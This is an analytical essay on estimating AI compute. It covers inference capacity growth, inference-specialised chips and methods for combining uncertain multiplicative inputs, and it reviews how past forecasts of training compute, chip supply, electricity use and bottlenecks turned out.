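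Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The growth in capacity is less than half the tenfold rise in token use.

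The index differs from a count in H100-equivalents mainly in how it values Blackwell:

| Comparison | Peak 8-bit speed | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 relative to one H200 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| One Rubin relative to one GB300 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Blackwell's share of the world total, mid-2026 | 50% | 73% |

Google's TPUv7 accounts for another 14% of the world's agentic capacity, which leaves 13% for all other chips, including millions of Hoppers. A forecaster who estimated capacity from FLOP/s would greatly overestimate how many agents those older chips could serve.

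The table also suggests that the 4.6-fold growth won't last. Much of it came from replacing Hopper with Blackwell, and the index shows a much smaller gain from Blackwell to Rubin. The capacity added by new sales is already growing more slowly, with chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 adding 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier.

### Chips built for inference

Newer designs will make peak speed an even worse guide. Google's latest TPUs come in a training version, the 8t, and an inference version, the 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the 8t as 25% faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but the 8i as having 32% more memory bandwidth and a third more memory. A forecaster who compared the two by peak FLOP/s would rank them in the wrong order for decode.

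Some chips store everything in SRAM, a much faster memory on the processor itself, instead of HBM. A rack of Nvidia's Groq 3 chips has 40,000 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 70 times as much as a GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The Groq rack holds only 128 gigabytes, so Kimi K2.6's parameters alone would fill four racks. HBM supply can't be used to estimate how many such chips companies can make, as *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out.

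Other companies are specialising their chips too. Amazon's new Trainium3SR system runs prefill on an ordinary Trainium3 and decode on an SRAM chip, which raised one model's speed from just over 400 to 2,200 tokens a second, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, doesn't train models. As such chips spread, forecasters will have to exclude them when estimating how many chips are available for training.

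### Modelled and measured performance

Like Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the index models what the hardware could do and leaves out the quality of the software. When Epoch AI checked it with the newer Kimi K3, a GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled figure. An error of the same proportion for every chip wouldn't affect the growth rate, but if software for the newest chips is less mature than for older ones, the 4.6-fold growth is too high.

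A single workload can't represent every use. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents' needs for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity vary substantially with the task and the model. A chip that does well with 262,000 tokens of cached context may have a smaller advantage with short, new prompts.

Benchmarks on real hardware avoid the software problem, but their results depend on the unit. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many agents as the H200 on this measure. The advantage in the index is 8 times per chip. Since a GB300 draws more power than an H200, the measured advantage per chip would be larger than 20 times. But the 20-fold figure is NVIDIA's best result, for one model and one speed target.

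Blackwell can lose its lead when performance is measured per dollar. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in a test with single-turn requests. SemiAnalysis has also added coding-agent sessions to InferenceX, so Epoch AI has measured data much closer to the workload in its index.

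## How the errors combine

Every estimate so far multiplies several uncertain inputs, so their errors multiply too. If a forecaster overestimates two inputs by 20% each, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). This example comes from *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), a study of when it helps to break a question into parts. Errors can also offset one another. The uncertainty of the result depends on how wide each input's range is and on whether the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

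### Errors as factors

When inputs are multiplied together, their errors are better stated as factors than as percentages. If one input is twice its true value and another is half, the errors cancel, but if one is 50% too high and another is 50% too low, the product is 25% too low, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Reducing Uncertainty in LCI* compares the two notations for the number 20. Plus or minus 50% means 10 to 30, while a factor of 2 means 10 to 40. A factor of 10 means 2 to 200, which is very hard to express as a plus-or-minus percentage.

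On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 40 are equally far from 20. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so you can combine independent errors as you would for a sum, by adding their squares and taking the square root:

ln(combined factor) = √[(ln factor 1)² + (ln factor 2)² + …]

With five independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2 at 90% confidence, this gives:

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

There is then a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 4.7 of the estimate. If all five inputs were off by the full factor of 2 in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2^5 = 32. With independent errors, the result would be that far off only about once in 4,000 cases.

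The square-root rule is exact if each input has a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulas for this case that need only a desk calculator.

Because the rule squares the errors, the widest range largely determines the combined error. The table applies the rule to the largest training run that the world's chips might support, treating each range as a 90% interval. For the number of chips, the table uses a factor of 1.5, which is typical of Epoch AI's sales estimates.

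| Input | Range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips running worldwide | two-thirds to 1.5 times the estimate | 1.5 |
| Share of them in one run | 2.5–26% | 3.2 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 1.3 |
| Length of run | 2–9 months | 2.1 |
| Size of run | | 4.4 |

Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce the combined factor only from 4.4 to 4.1, while knowing the share would reduce it to 2.4. For this question, a forecaster would therefore gain more from studying how companies divide up their chips than from counting chips more carefully.

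### Inputs that move together

The square-root rule gives too narrow a range if the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. If every pair of the five inputs has a correlation of 0.2, the combined factor rises from 4.7 to 8. At 0.5 it is about 15, and at 1 it is the full 32.

Some inputs are correlated because they have a common cause. In its 2024 model of the limits on training runs, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data centre power and growth in GPU production, since companies that invest heavily in GPUs will also invest in power. It assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the amounts of text, images and video on the internet.

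Other correlations narrow the range. Epoch AI assumed that developers would train for longer if chips improved slowly, and set the correlation at −0.7. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when they are independent, but only 1.7 when their correlation is −0.7.

Two of the correlations in Epoch AI's table seem to have the wrong sign. The table lists a correlation of +0.5 between the length of training runs and growth in GPU production, and the same for growth in power. But Epoch reasons that developers will train for longer if chips or power are scarce, which would make both correlations negative. If the model used the signs in the table, its ranges for the power and chip ceilings are probably somewhat too wide.

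Inputs can also share an error because they come from the same source. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips each large cloud company owns by dividing up its estimate of Nvidia's total sales. If that total is 15% too low, the estimates for all the companies will tend to be too low, and adding them together won't cancel the error.

Ignoring a positive correlation between two inputs makes the estimated range too narrow. Epoch AI estimated the price of Nvidia's GB300 by adding a premium of 10–20% to the GB200's price of $33,000–42,000. It assumed that the premium and the GB200's price were uncorrelated and got $38,000–49,000. If a high price always came with a high premium, the range would be about $36,000–50,000. The difference is small here because the premium is a minor part of the price.

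### From size to time

Most people who ask about a compute limit want to know when it will matter. You can convert an error in size into an error in time:

shift in years = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table does this for the five inputs at two growth rates.

| Correlation between inputs | Combined factor | Shift at 4× a year | Shift at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
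| 0.2 | 8 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 32 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

Even a 4.7-fold error moves the date by only a year or two, which is the main reason we can still use rough estimates to predict when scaling will reach a limit.

The conversion assumes that the limit is fixed. If the limit is also growing, the date depends on how quickly demand catches up with it. The largest training run about doubles each year relative to the supply of new chips, so an error of a factor of 4.7 in the remaining gap shifts the date by 2.2 years. If the run grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year relative to supply, and the same error would shift the date by 3.3 years.

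### Uncertain growth rates

A wrong growth rate does more damage than a wrong starting point, because the error compounds every year. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that GPU production would grow by 30–100% a year. After one year, the two ends of that range are only a factor of 1.5 apart. After six years:

1.3^6 ≈ 4.8

2^6 = 64

The high case is now 13 times the low case. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 61% a year, or 17-fold growth in total, so the uncertainty is a factor of 3.6 in either direction. That is more than three independent inputs would produce if each were off by a factor of 2.

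The error grows this fast because the same growth rate applies every year. If each year's growth varied independently within the range, good years would offset bad ones and the uncertainty after six years would be only a factor of 1.7. But the causes of slow growth, such as a shortage of cleanrooms or a cautious supplier, tend to last for years.

It is therefore harder to estimate when AI scaling will reach a distant limit than a near one. Production would take 3.3 years to grow tenfold if it grew 100% a year, and 8.8 years if it grew 30% a year.

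Smaller disagreements about growth matter less. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, compared with 2.5-fold in Epoch AI's recent sales data. At these two rates, the totals would differ by 37% after three years and by almost a factor of two after six.

Growth rates can also be measured more precisely over a longer period. If two independent estimates of the number of chips sold are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the yearly growth factor is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 when the estimates are one year apart, but only 1.2 when they are three years apart. An error that lowers both estimates by the same proportion, such as assuming chip prices 10% too high in both years, doesn't affect the growth rate.

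### The lowest of several uncertain ceilings

The largest possible run depends on whichever input has the lowest ceiling. Estimating each ceiling and taking the lowest usually gives too high a figure.

Take two independent ceilings with the same median, such as power and chips. The median is the value that each ceiling has a 50% chance of exceeding. But a run of that size needs both power and chips, and the chance that both ceilings are high enough is only 25%. To find a size with a 50% chance, you need a level that each ceiling has a 71% chance of exceeding:

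0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5

The median of the lower of the two ceilings is at the 29th percentile of either one's distribution. With four such ceilings, the median of the lowest is at the 16th percentile.

This bias grows with the uncertainty in the ceilings. If two independent ceilings are each uncertain by a factor of 2 at 90% confidence, the median of the lower one is about 80% of their shared median, and if the factor is 10, it is less than half. Positive correlation reduces the bias, because the ceilings are then more likely to be high together.

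In Epoch AI's ranges for 2030, the power ceiling has the lowest middle value of the four, at 2e29 FLOP. If the ceilings were independent and log-normal, the median of the lowest ceiling would be about 1e29 FLOP, half as much. There would also be about a 30% chance that the chip ceiling was below the power ceiling, even though the middle of the chip range is more than three times as high. Naming one binding constraint years ahead is therefore risky.

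The bias reverses when a developer can choose the better of two options, such as a single campus or a network of sites. If the two options are independent and have the same median, the median of the better one falls at the 71st percentile of either option's distribution.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root rule works for simple products but not for the lowest of several ceilings, and it becomes awkward when a calculation includes sums or percentages that can't exceed 100%. In these cases forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that You and colleagues applied to Nvidia's sales. They make thousands of draws and take the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the 90% interval.

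For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI chose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each input and fitted a flexible curve, called a metalog distribution, to the three values. It kept percentages between 0 and 100 and didn't allow negative growth. It then used a Gaussian copula to make correlated inputs tend to rise and fall together.

The model used these whole distributions when it took the lower or higher of two ceilings. This accounts for the bias described above, which comparing medians would miss.

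A smaller simulation shows how close the desk-calculator method can come. Epoch AI estimated the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from the two campuses that serve Anthropic, with 500,000 to 1 million chips at one and 190,000 to 540,000 at the other. It assumed that the campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. Each run of the simulation adds the chip counts for the two campuses and divides the sum by both shares.

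The simulation gave a median of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million. The square-root rule gives almost the same result. The campuses add up to about 1 million chips, uncertain by a factor of 1.34, and the two shares are uncertain by factors of 1.1 and 1.22. Combining all three uncertainties gives a factor of 1.44, so the central estimate of 1.8 million has an interval of 1.3–2.6 million. Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of both intervals.

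The shape of the distribution assumed for each input often matters little. When Epoch AI switched its price ranges for AMD's chips and Google's TPUs to log-normal distributions, the medians and intervals barely changed.

Mistakes in the model matter more, and the interval doesn't account for them. Epoch AI found that a bug had made its Nvidia model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Epoch AI also acknowledges "some guesswork" in the ranges behind its estimates of each AI developer's computing power. Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand makes the percentiles steadier but doesn't make those ranges more accurate.

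### What a single best guess hides

Multiplying one best guess for each input gives a single number, and taking that number as the answer treats every input as certain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. The paradox is that intelligent life seems bound to exist elsewhere in a galaxy with so many stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of it.

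"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of having none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random from their ranges instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of stars with intelligent life was still 100, but a minority of very high results pulled it up. Half of the draws gave an expected number of such stars below nine, and many gave less than one.

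They found the same pattern in real estimates. They repeatedly drew a value for each factor at random from published values and multiplied them together. The mean was 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance of a result below one.

The inputs to a compute estimate are far better understood than the origin of life, so the effect is much smaller, but it can still change a decision. Suppose a five-input estimate puts the largest possible run at 2e29 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of 4.7. Someone who looks only at the best guess would conclude that a run of 1e29 FLOP is possible, but given the uncertainty, there is a 23% chance that it isn't.

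### Does breaking a question into parts help?

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested whether people estimate better when they break a question into parts. They gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts such as the population, the percentage who smoked and the number of cigarettes each smoker used.

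The researchers compared direct answers with answers built from parts 13 times, across three groups of students. The typical error was larger for answers built from parts in only one comparison. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers built from parts. Building from parts helped most on the questions that students knew least about. It made almost no difference for the number of families in the country, which most students could guess fairly well.

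MacGregor and Armstrong then looked for cases where the method fails. They randomly assigned 280 people to answer directly or in parts, using ten questions. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and four had answers of about 4,000 or less. The table shows the average factor by which people were wrong on five of the questions.

| Question | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
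| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking the estimates into parts improved five of the six large ones but worsened three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median gain of about 20-fold on the large estimates, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing is the better comparison and gives an improvement of about threefold, since the median error fell from a factor of 27 to a factor of 8.5.

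People did badly on the immigration question because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. They had to start with the US population, and the typical guess was off by a factor of two. Their errors in the different parts weren't independent either.

Compute estimates mostly meet the conditions for success. The totals are enormous and unfamiliar, and forecasters can look up many of the parts, whereas the people in these experiments had to guess them. But if a company discloses its total, an estimate built from guessed parts is likely to be less accurate than the disclosed figure.

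*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends breaking a question down in more than one way and combining the answers. If two independent estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 4.7, averaging them on a logarithmic scale reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 3. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated OpenAI's chips both from power and from spending.

Breaking estimates into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who used this method expected about 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. Shlyakhter's *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994) compared past physical measurements, population projections and energy projections with later values, and found that experts had also been too confident in their stated ranges.

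Forecasters should therefore widen each input's range before combining them. If five inputs that seem uncertain by a factor of 2 are really uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 12 instead of 4.7. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, that would shift a forecast date by 2.7 years instead of 1.7.

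## How past estimates turned out

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 3.5 months. Forecasters soon calculated when that growth would have to stop. Enough time has passed to check their forecasts, along with several later estimates of chips and electricity.

### The tenfold trend

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from cost. The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and Carey put its cost at about $10 million. He assumed that no company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Computing was getting cheaper only slowly, so by his calculation the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years:

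$20 billion ÷ $10 million = 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold steps

3.3 × 1.13 to 1.39 years ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

That put the end of the trend between early 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend $200 billion could have continued it until 2023 or 2024, and a thousandfold improvement in hardware would have added another three or four years. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years. An error in his formula for cost growth makes the individual times 7–9% too long, which hardly matters here.

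Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made a similar calculation for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their unit was the petaFLOPS-day, which is 1e15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. It cost about $450 on Google's cloud. The trend implied a model of about a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021:

1 million × $450 = $450 million

If the compute used to train the largest AI models kept doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of a single training run would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023 and the yearly output of the US economy in June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would still pass US output by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

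The figures suggest that growth in training compute had slowed by 2020. GPT-3, released that year, used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 model at the start of the trend. AlphaGo Zero had already reached 300,000 times in 2017, so the record only doubled in the next two and a half years. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so ending the trend there made growth look faster than it was. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute grew between five- and sixfold a year on average.

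Growth has stayed near that rate. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1e23 FLOP, and training Grok 4 five years later took 1,600 times as much, which is growth of 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

Both forecasts were therefore right that tenfold growth would end, but it ended long before anyone ran out of money. The training run that Nesov estimated for 2026 would use 200,000 H100s for three months and cost about $0.9 billion at $2 per H100-hour. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the cost of a run would reach Carey's $20 billion in late 2028.

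The opposite forecast did much worse. Carey quoted Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware. If it had, the largest run by mid-2023 would have used about 2e28 FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4's.

Cost arguments are good at estimating when a trend this steep must end, because a tenfold error in the budget moves the date by only about a year. But they don't show how fast compute will grow afterwards. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms, and advised governments to attract researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Compute grew four- to fivefold a year, which left far more room for scaling than their advice suggests.

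### Two chip counts from 2022

CSET's *AI and Compute* also checked the trend against the supply of chips. Nvidia had about 15% of the 123 million GPUs shipped in one quarter of 2021, and 37% of its revenue came from data centres:

123 million × 15% × 4 quarters ≈ 75 million Nvidia GPUs a year

75 million × 37% ≈ 28 million for data centres

Other makers brought the total to 35 million chips a year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all of these chips for three years.

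Nvidia reportedly shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI. CSET's estimate was about ten times too high because it treated a share of revenue as a share of units. A data-centre GPU costs far more than a gaming GPU, so 37% of the revenue came from a much smaller share of the chips. CSET acknowledged in a footnote that its count was probably too high for this reason. Because the trend was so steep, correcting the count would have brought the date forward by only about a year.

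The same report made a much better estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. It assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and calculated that training would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 7,600 GPUs for a year. That is 3.9e25 FLOP, less than twice the 2.1e25 that Epoch AI later estimated. Leaked figures of 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes to SemiAnalysis, come to about 6,500 GPUs for a year.

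This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. By the model formula, 3.9e25 FLOP would have trained a 17.5-trillion-parameter model on only about 370 billion tokens. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* notes that GPT-4 reportedly has around 2 trillion parameters, so OpenAI evidently trained a much smaller model on much more text.

### The gigawatt sites that didn't exist

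Riché (2024), in *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, made the case from electricity. He allowed about 1 kilowatt per GPU and assumed that each new GPT model would use ten times as many GPUs:

GPT-4: 25,000 GPUs × 1 kW = 25 MW

GPT-5: 250,000 GPUs × 1 kW = 250 MW

GPT-6: 2.5 million GPUs × 1 kW = 2.5 GW

The largest data centre he had found used about 150 MW. If a site for GPT-6 took four years to build, the number of GPUs could grow only 1.8-fold a year. He expected overall progress, including better chips and software, to slow from at least sixfold a year to fourfold.

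Riché gave his claim a probability of 33% and conceded that the title overstated it. Nesov replied that a developer could split training across several data centres, as Google had already done with Gemini Ultra. He thought a project costing more than a billion dollars could probably get this working on schedule. Riché then lowered his probability to 15%, though he still wondered how well split training would work with 20 data centres and a model of 100 trillion parameters.

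Developers have since trained models across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how Microsoft, Google and others are linking gigawatt-scale data centres, so that a developer could split a 10-gigawatt training run into ten parts.

The large sites also arrived sooner than Riché expected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus (1,037 MW of IT power), Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Abilene site (824 MW) as the three largest in November 2026. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest.

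Riché also overestimated the power a site for his GPT-6 would need, at 2.5 GW. He based his estimate on the A100, and 2.5 million A100s have the computing power of about 800,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site had nearly that much computing power by May 2026, two years after Riché's post. Its IT power is 676 MW, or roughly 880 MW with cooling. Riché's estimate failed because builders needed about two years instead of four, and because newer chips do far more work per watt.

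He was partly right about GPT-5. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Transformer. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably about half of the roughly 500,000 that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed those chips for users and experiments, and only Colossus was thought to be large enough to hold the whole run. Reinforcement learning also gave similar gains with much less compute. So a lack of large sites contributed to a pause, but so did a general shortage of chips and the option of using reinforcement learning instead.

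Josh You of Epoch AI expected in 2025 that nobody would pretrain another model at 1e27 FLOP until 2027. If Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is right, pretraining at that scale resumed a year earlier than expected.

Forecasts for individual sites have done well on size but were often too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used satellite images and permits to predict that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Prometheus in May. Epoch AI's later data show that New Carlisle reached 1 GW by late March and Colossus 2 did so between April and July. Prometheus still seems to be slightly below 1 GW.

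### Musk's tenfold growth every six months

In early 2024, Elon Musk said that the AI computing power coming online seemed to be growing tenfold every six months. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) checked this against SemiAnalysis's records of packaging, memory and server production and found growth of 50–60% a quarter since early 2023, or about 2.3- to 2.6-fold every six months.

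The SemiAnalysis measurement implies growth of between 5-fold and 6.6-fold over a year, while Musk's rate implies 100-fold. Epoch AI later found that quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which supports the SemiAnalysis measurement.

Growth of 55% a quarter would have been a poor forecast. At that rate, the world's AI computing power would have grown about 190-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. It is on course to grow about 30-fold, from roughly 1.6 million H100 equivalents to 50 million. A careful count can establish how fast computing power grew last year, but growth may not continue at the same rate.

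Musk also predicted that in 2025 companies wouldn't find enough electricity to run all their chips. Patel and colleagues thought he was mostly right about the physical limits. Some sites had trouble getting power, but the world's stock of chips tripled that year.

### Electricity for AI in 2026 and 2027

The IEA had suggested in early 2024 that AI data centres would use 90 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026. Patel and colleagues converted this into chips:

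90 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10 GW

10 GW ÷ 1,400 W ≈ 7.3 million H100s

The conversion omits cooling and idle time because their effects cancel. In the example, equipment runs at 80% of its rated power on average, and cooling and other losses add 25%. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the average draw from the grid equals the rated IT power.

They argued that the IEA's figure was too low, because by the end of 2024 Nvidia alone would have shipped chips that needed as much power as more than 5 million H100s. They expected AI's power demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025 and reach about 40 GW in 2026.

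Chip sales data support them. The chips sold by the end of 2024 needed about 13 GW, or 11 GW without cooling. All the chips sold by the end of 2026 should need about 50 GW of IT power, or 40 GW if 80% of them are running. Average use over the year would be lower because many of the chips arrived partway through it. An average of 30 GW in operation would use roughly 200–260 TWh, depending on how hard the chips work, which is two to three times the IEA's figure.

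Some other estimates were far too high. One older worst-case estimate had data centres using 7,933 TWh in 2030, almost a quarter of the world's electricity. Patel and colleagues explain that many such estimates multiply forecasts of internet traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic, both of which are very hard to estimate. The IEA now expects about 1,000 TWh in 2030, an eighth of that worst case.

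Alex de Vries started from servers in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023). He considered a case in which Nvidia sold 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, each drawing between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts at full load:

1.5 million × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 85 TWh a year

1.5 million × 10.2 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 134 TWh a year

These figures cover only the servers sold in that one year. The servers Nvidia sells in 2026 alone will probably use close to the higher figure. Chips sold by all companies in 2026 need about 25 GW of IT power. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of that, its chips need 15 GW, or about 130 TWh a year at full load. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the figure for Nvidia's 2027 sales will be around 230 TWh.

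De Vries's estimate would then be too low by a factor of 1.7 at the top of his range and 2.7 at the bottom. His 1.5 million servers would hold 12 million GPUs, which may be more than Nvidia will sell in 2027. But he assumed at most 1,275 W per GPU, and a Rubin GPU needs more than twice that.

### Epoch AI's path to 2030

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It assumed that training compute would keep growing fourfold a year, so dividing 2e29 by four for each year before 2030 gives the run size implied for that year.

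| Year | Epoch AI's path | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5e25 FLOP | about 4e25 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| 2025 | 2e26 FLOP | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | 8e26 FLOP | 5e26 (Grok 4) or 1.3e27 (Nesov's estimate) |

The forecast has done well so far, but whether it is on track in 2026 depends on whether you accept Nesov's estimate. If you do, training compute is ahead of the forecast and has to grow 3.5-fold a year to reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030. If you count only the runs in Epoch AI's data, the record for training compute has barely risen since Grok 3 in early 2025, and compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year.

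Most of the training compute figures used to check forecasts are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, based on its hardware and training time, but Epoch AI infers many other models' compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A forecast that is off by a factor of two may therefore be as accurate as the data used to check it.

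The 2024 report was less accurate about how companies would use their chips. It assumed that one run could take 26% of the power capacity of US AI data centres. The largest runs have used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power. The United States has about 72% of that computing power, so those runs used the equivalent of less than 4% of the US total. The error doesn't show up in the table because the fourfold growth figure was based on past runs, not the supply estimate.

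Only the first year of AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, can be checked so far. The forecast was for the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year. Starting from the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025, that gives 27 million by mid-2026, compared with about 31 million in Epoch AI's data. The forecast was 13% too low, which is a small error, but growth over a single year is easy to forecast.

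### From packaging to power to wafers

Packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production in 2023 and early 2024. Patel and colleagues expected both to ease during 2024 and thought data-centre space and power would then limit AI. Epoch AI also expected power to be the first limit on training runs by 2030.

By 2026, chips were again the main concern. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in May that American AI companies couldn't get enough of them. Memory was scarce, and so were processor wafers, which Epoch AI had considered unlikely to be the main limit.

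Epoch AI had good reason to think so in 2024. It estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the wafers from TSMC's 5-nm process. It expected AI chip production to grow by at most 100% a year, and wafer production by 5–20%. If wafer production grew by 10%, AI's share would take about four years to rise from 5% to 60%:

5% × (2 ÷ 1.1)^t = 60%, so t ≈ 4.2 years

That would have been 2028. But AI took just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nm output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis projects 86% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

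The calculation treated advanced wafers as one pool, and it was roughly right for the whole pool, since AI still used only about 10% of those wafers in 2025. The shortage came when nearly all the main AI chip designers moved to the 3-nm process at once. TSMC had also been slow to expand. The Decoder reports that TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

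Epoch AI did describe how this might happen. It noted that Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nm output in 2023, and that Nvidia could outbid other customers in the same way. But it left that possibility out of its main forecast.

The limit kept moving partly because companies responded to each shortage. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity faster than planned. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. As packaging and power became easier to get, AI companies could use more wafers, and TSMC hadn't prepared for that demand. The limit could move back to power before the end of the decade, so Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 may still be right.

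### Counts and bottlenecks

In these cases, estimates that started from a count of chips or servers were usually right to within a factor of three. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's chips, measured in H100 equivalents, came within 7% of the company's own figures. CSET's supply estimate was off by a factor of ten, but it started from gaming GPUs and relied on a guess about how many went to data centres.

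Forecasts that a single bottleneck would slow growth have a worse record than counts of existing chips. Power and sites were scarce in 2024, but Riché overestimated how long sites would take to build and how much power they would need. Such forecasts require knowing how quickly suppliers will expand and whether buyers can find a substitute. Counting existing chips requires neither, so the worse record partly reflects a harder task.

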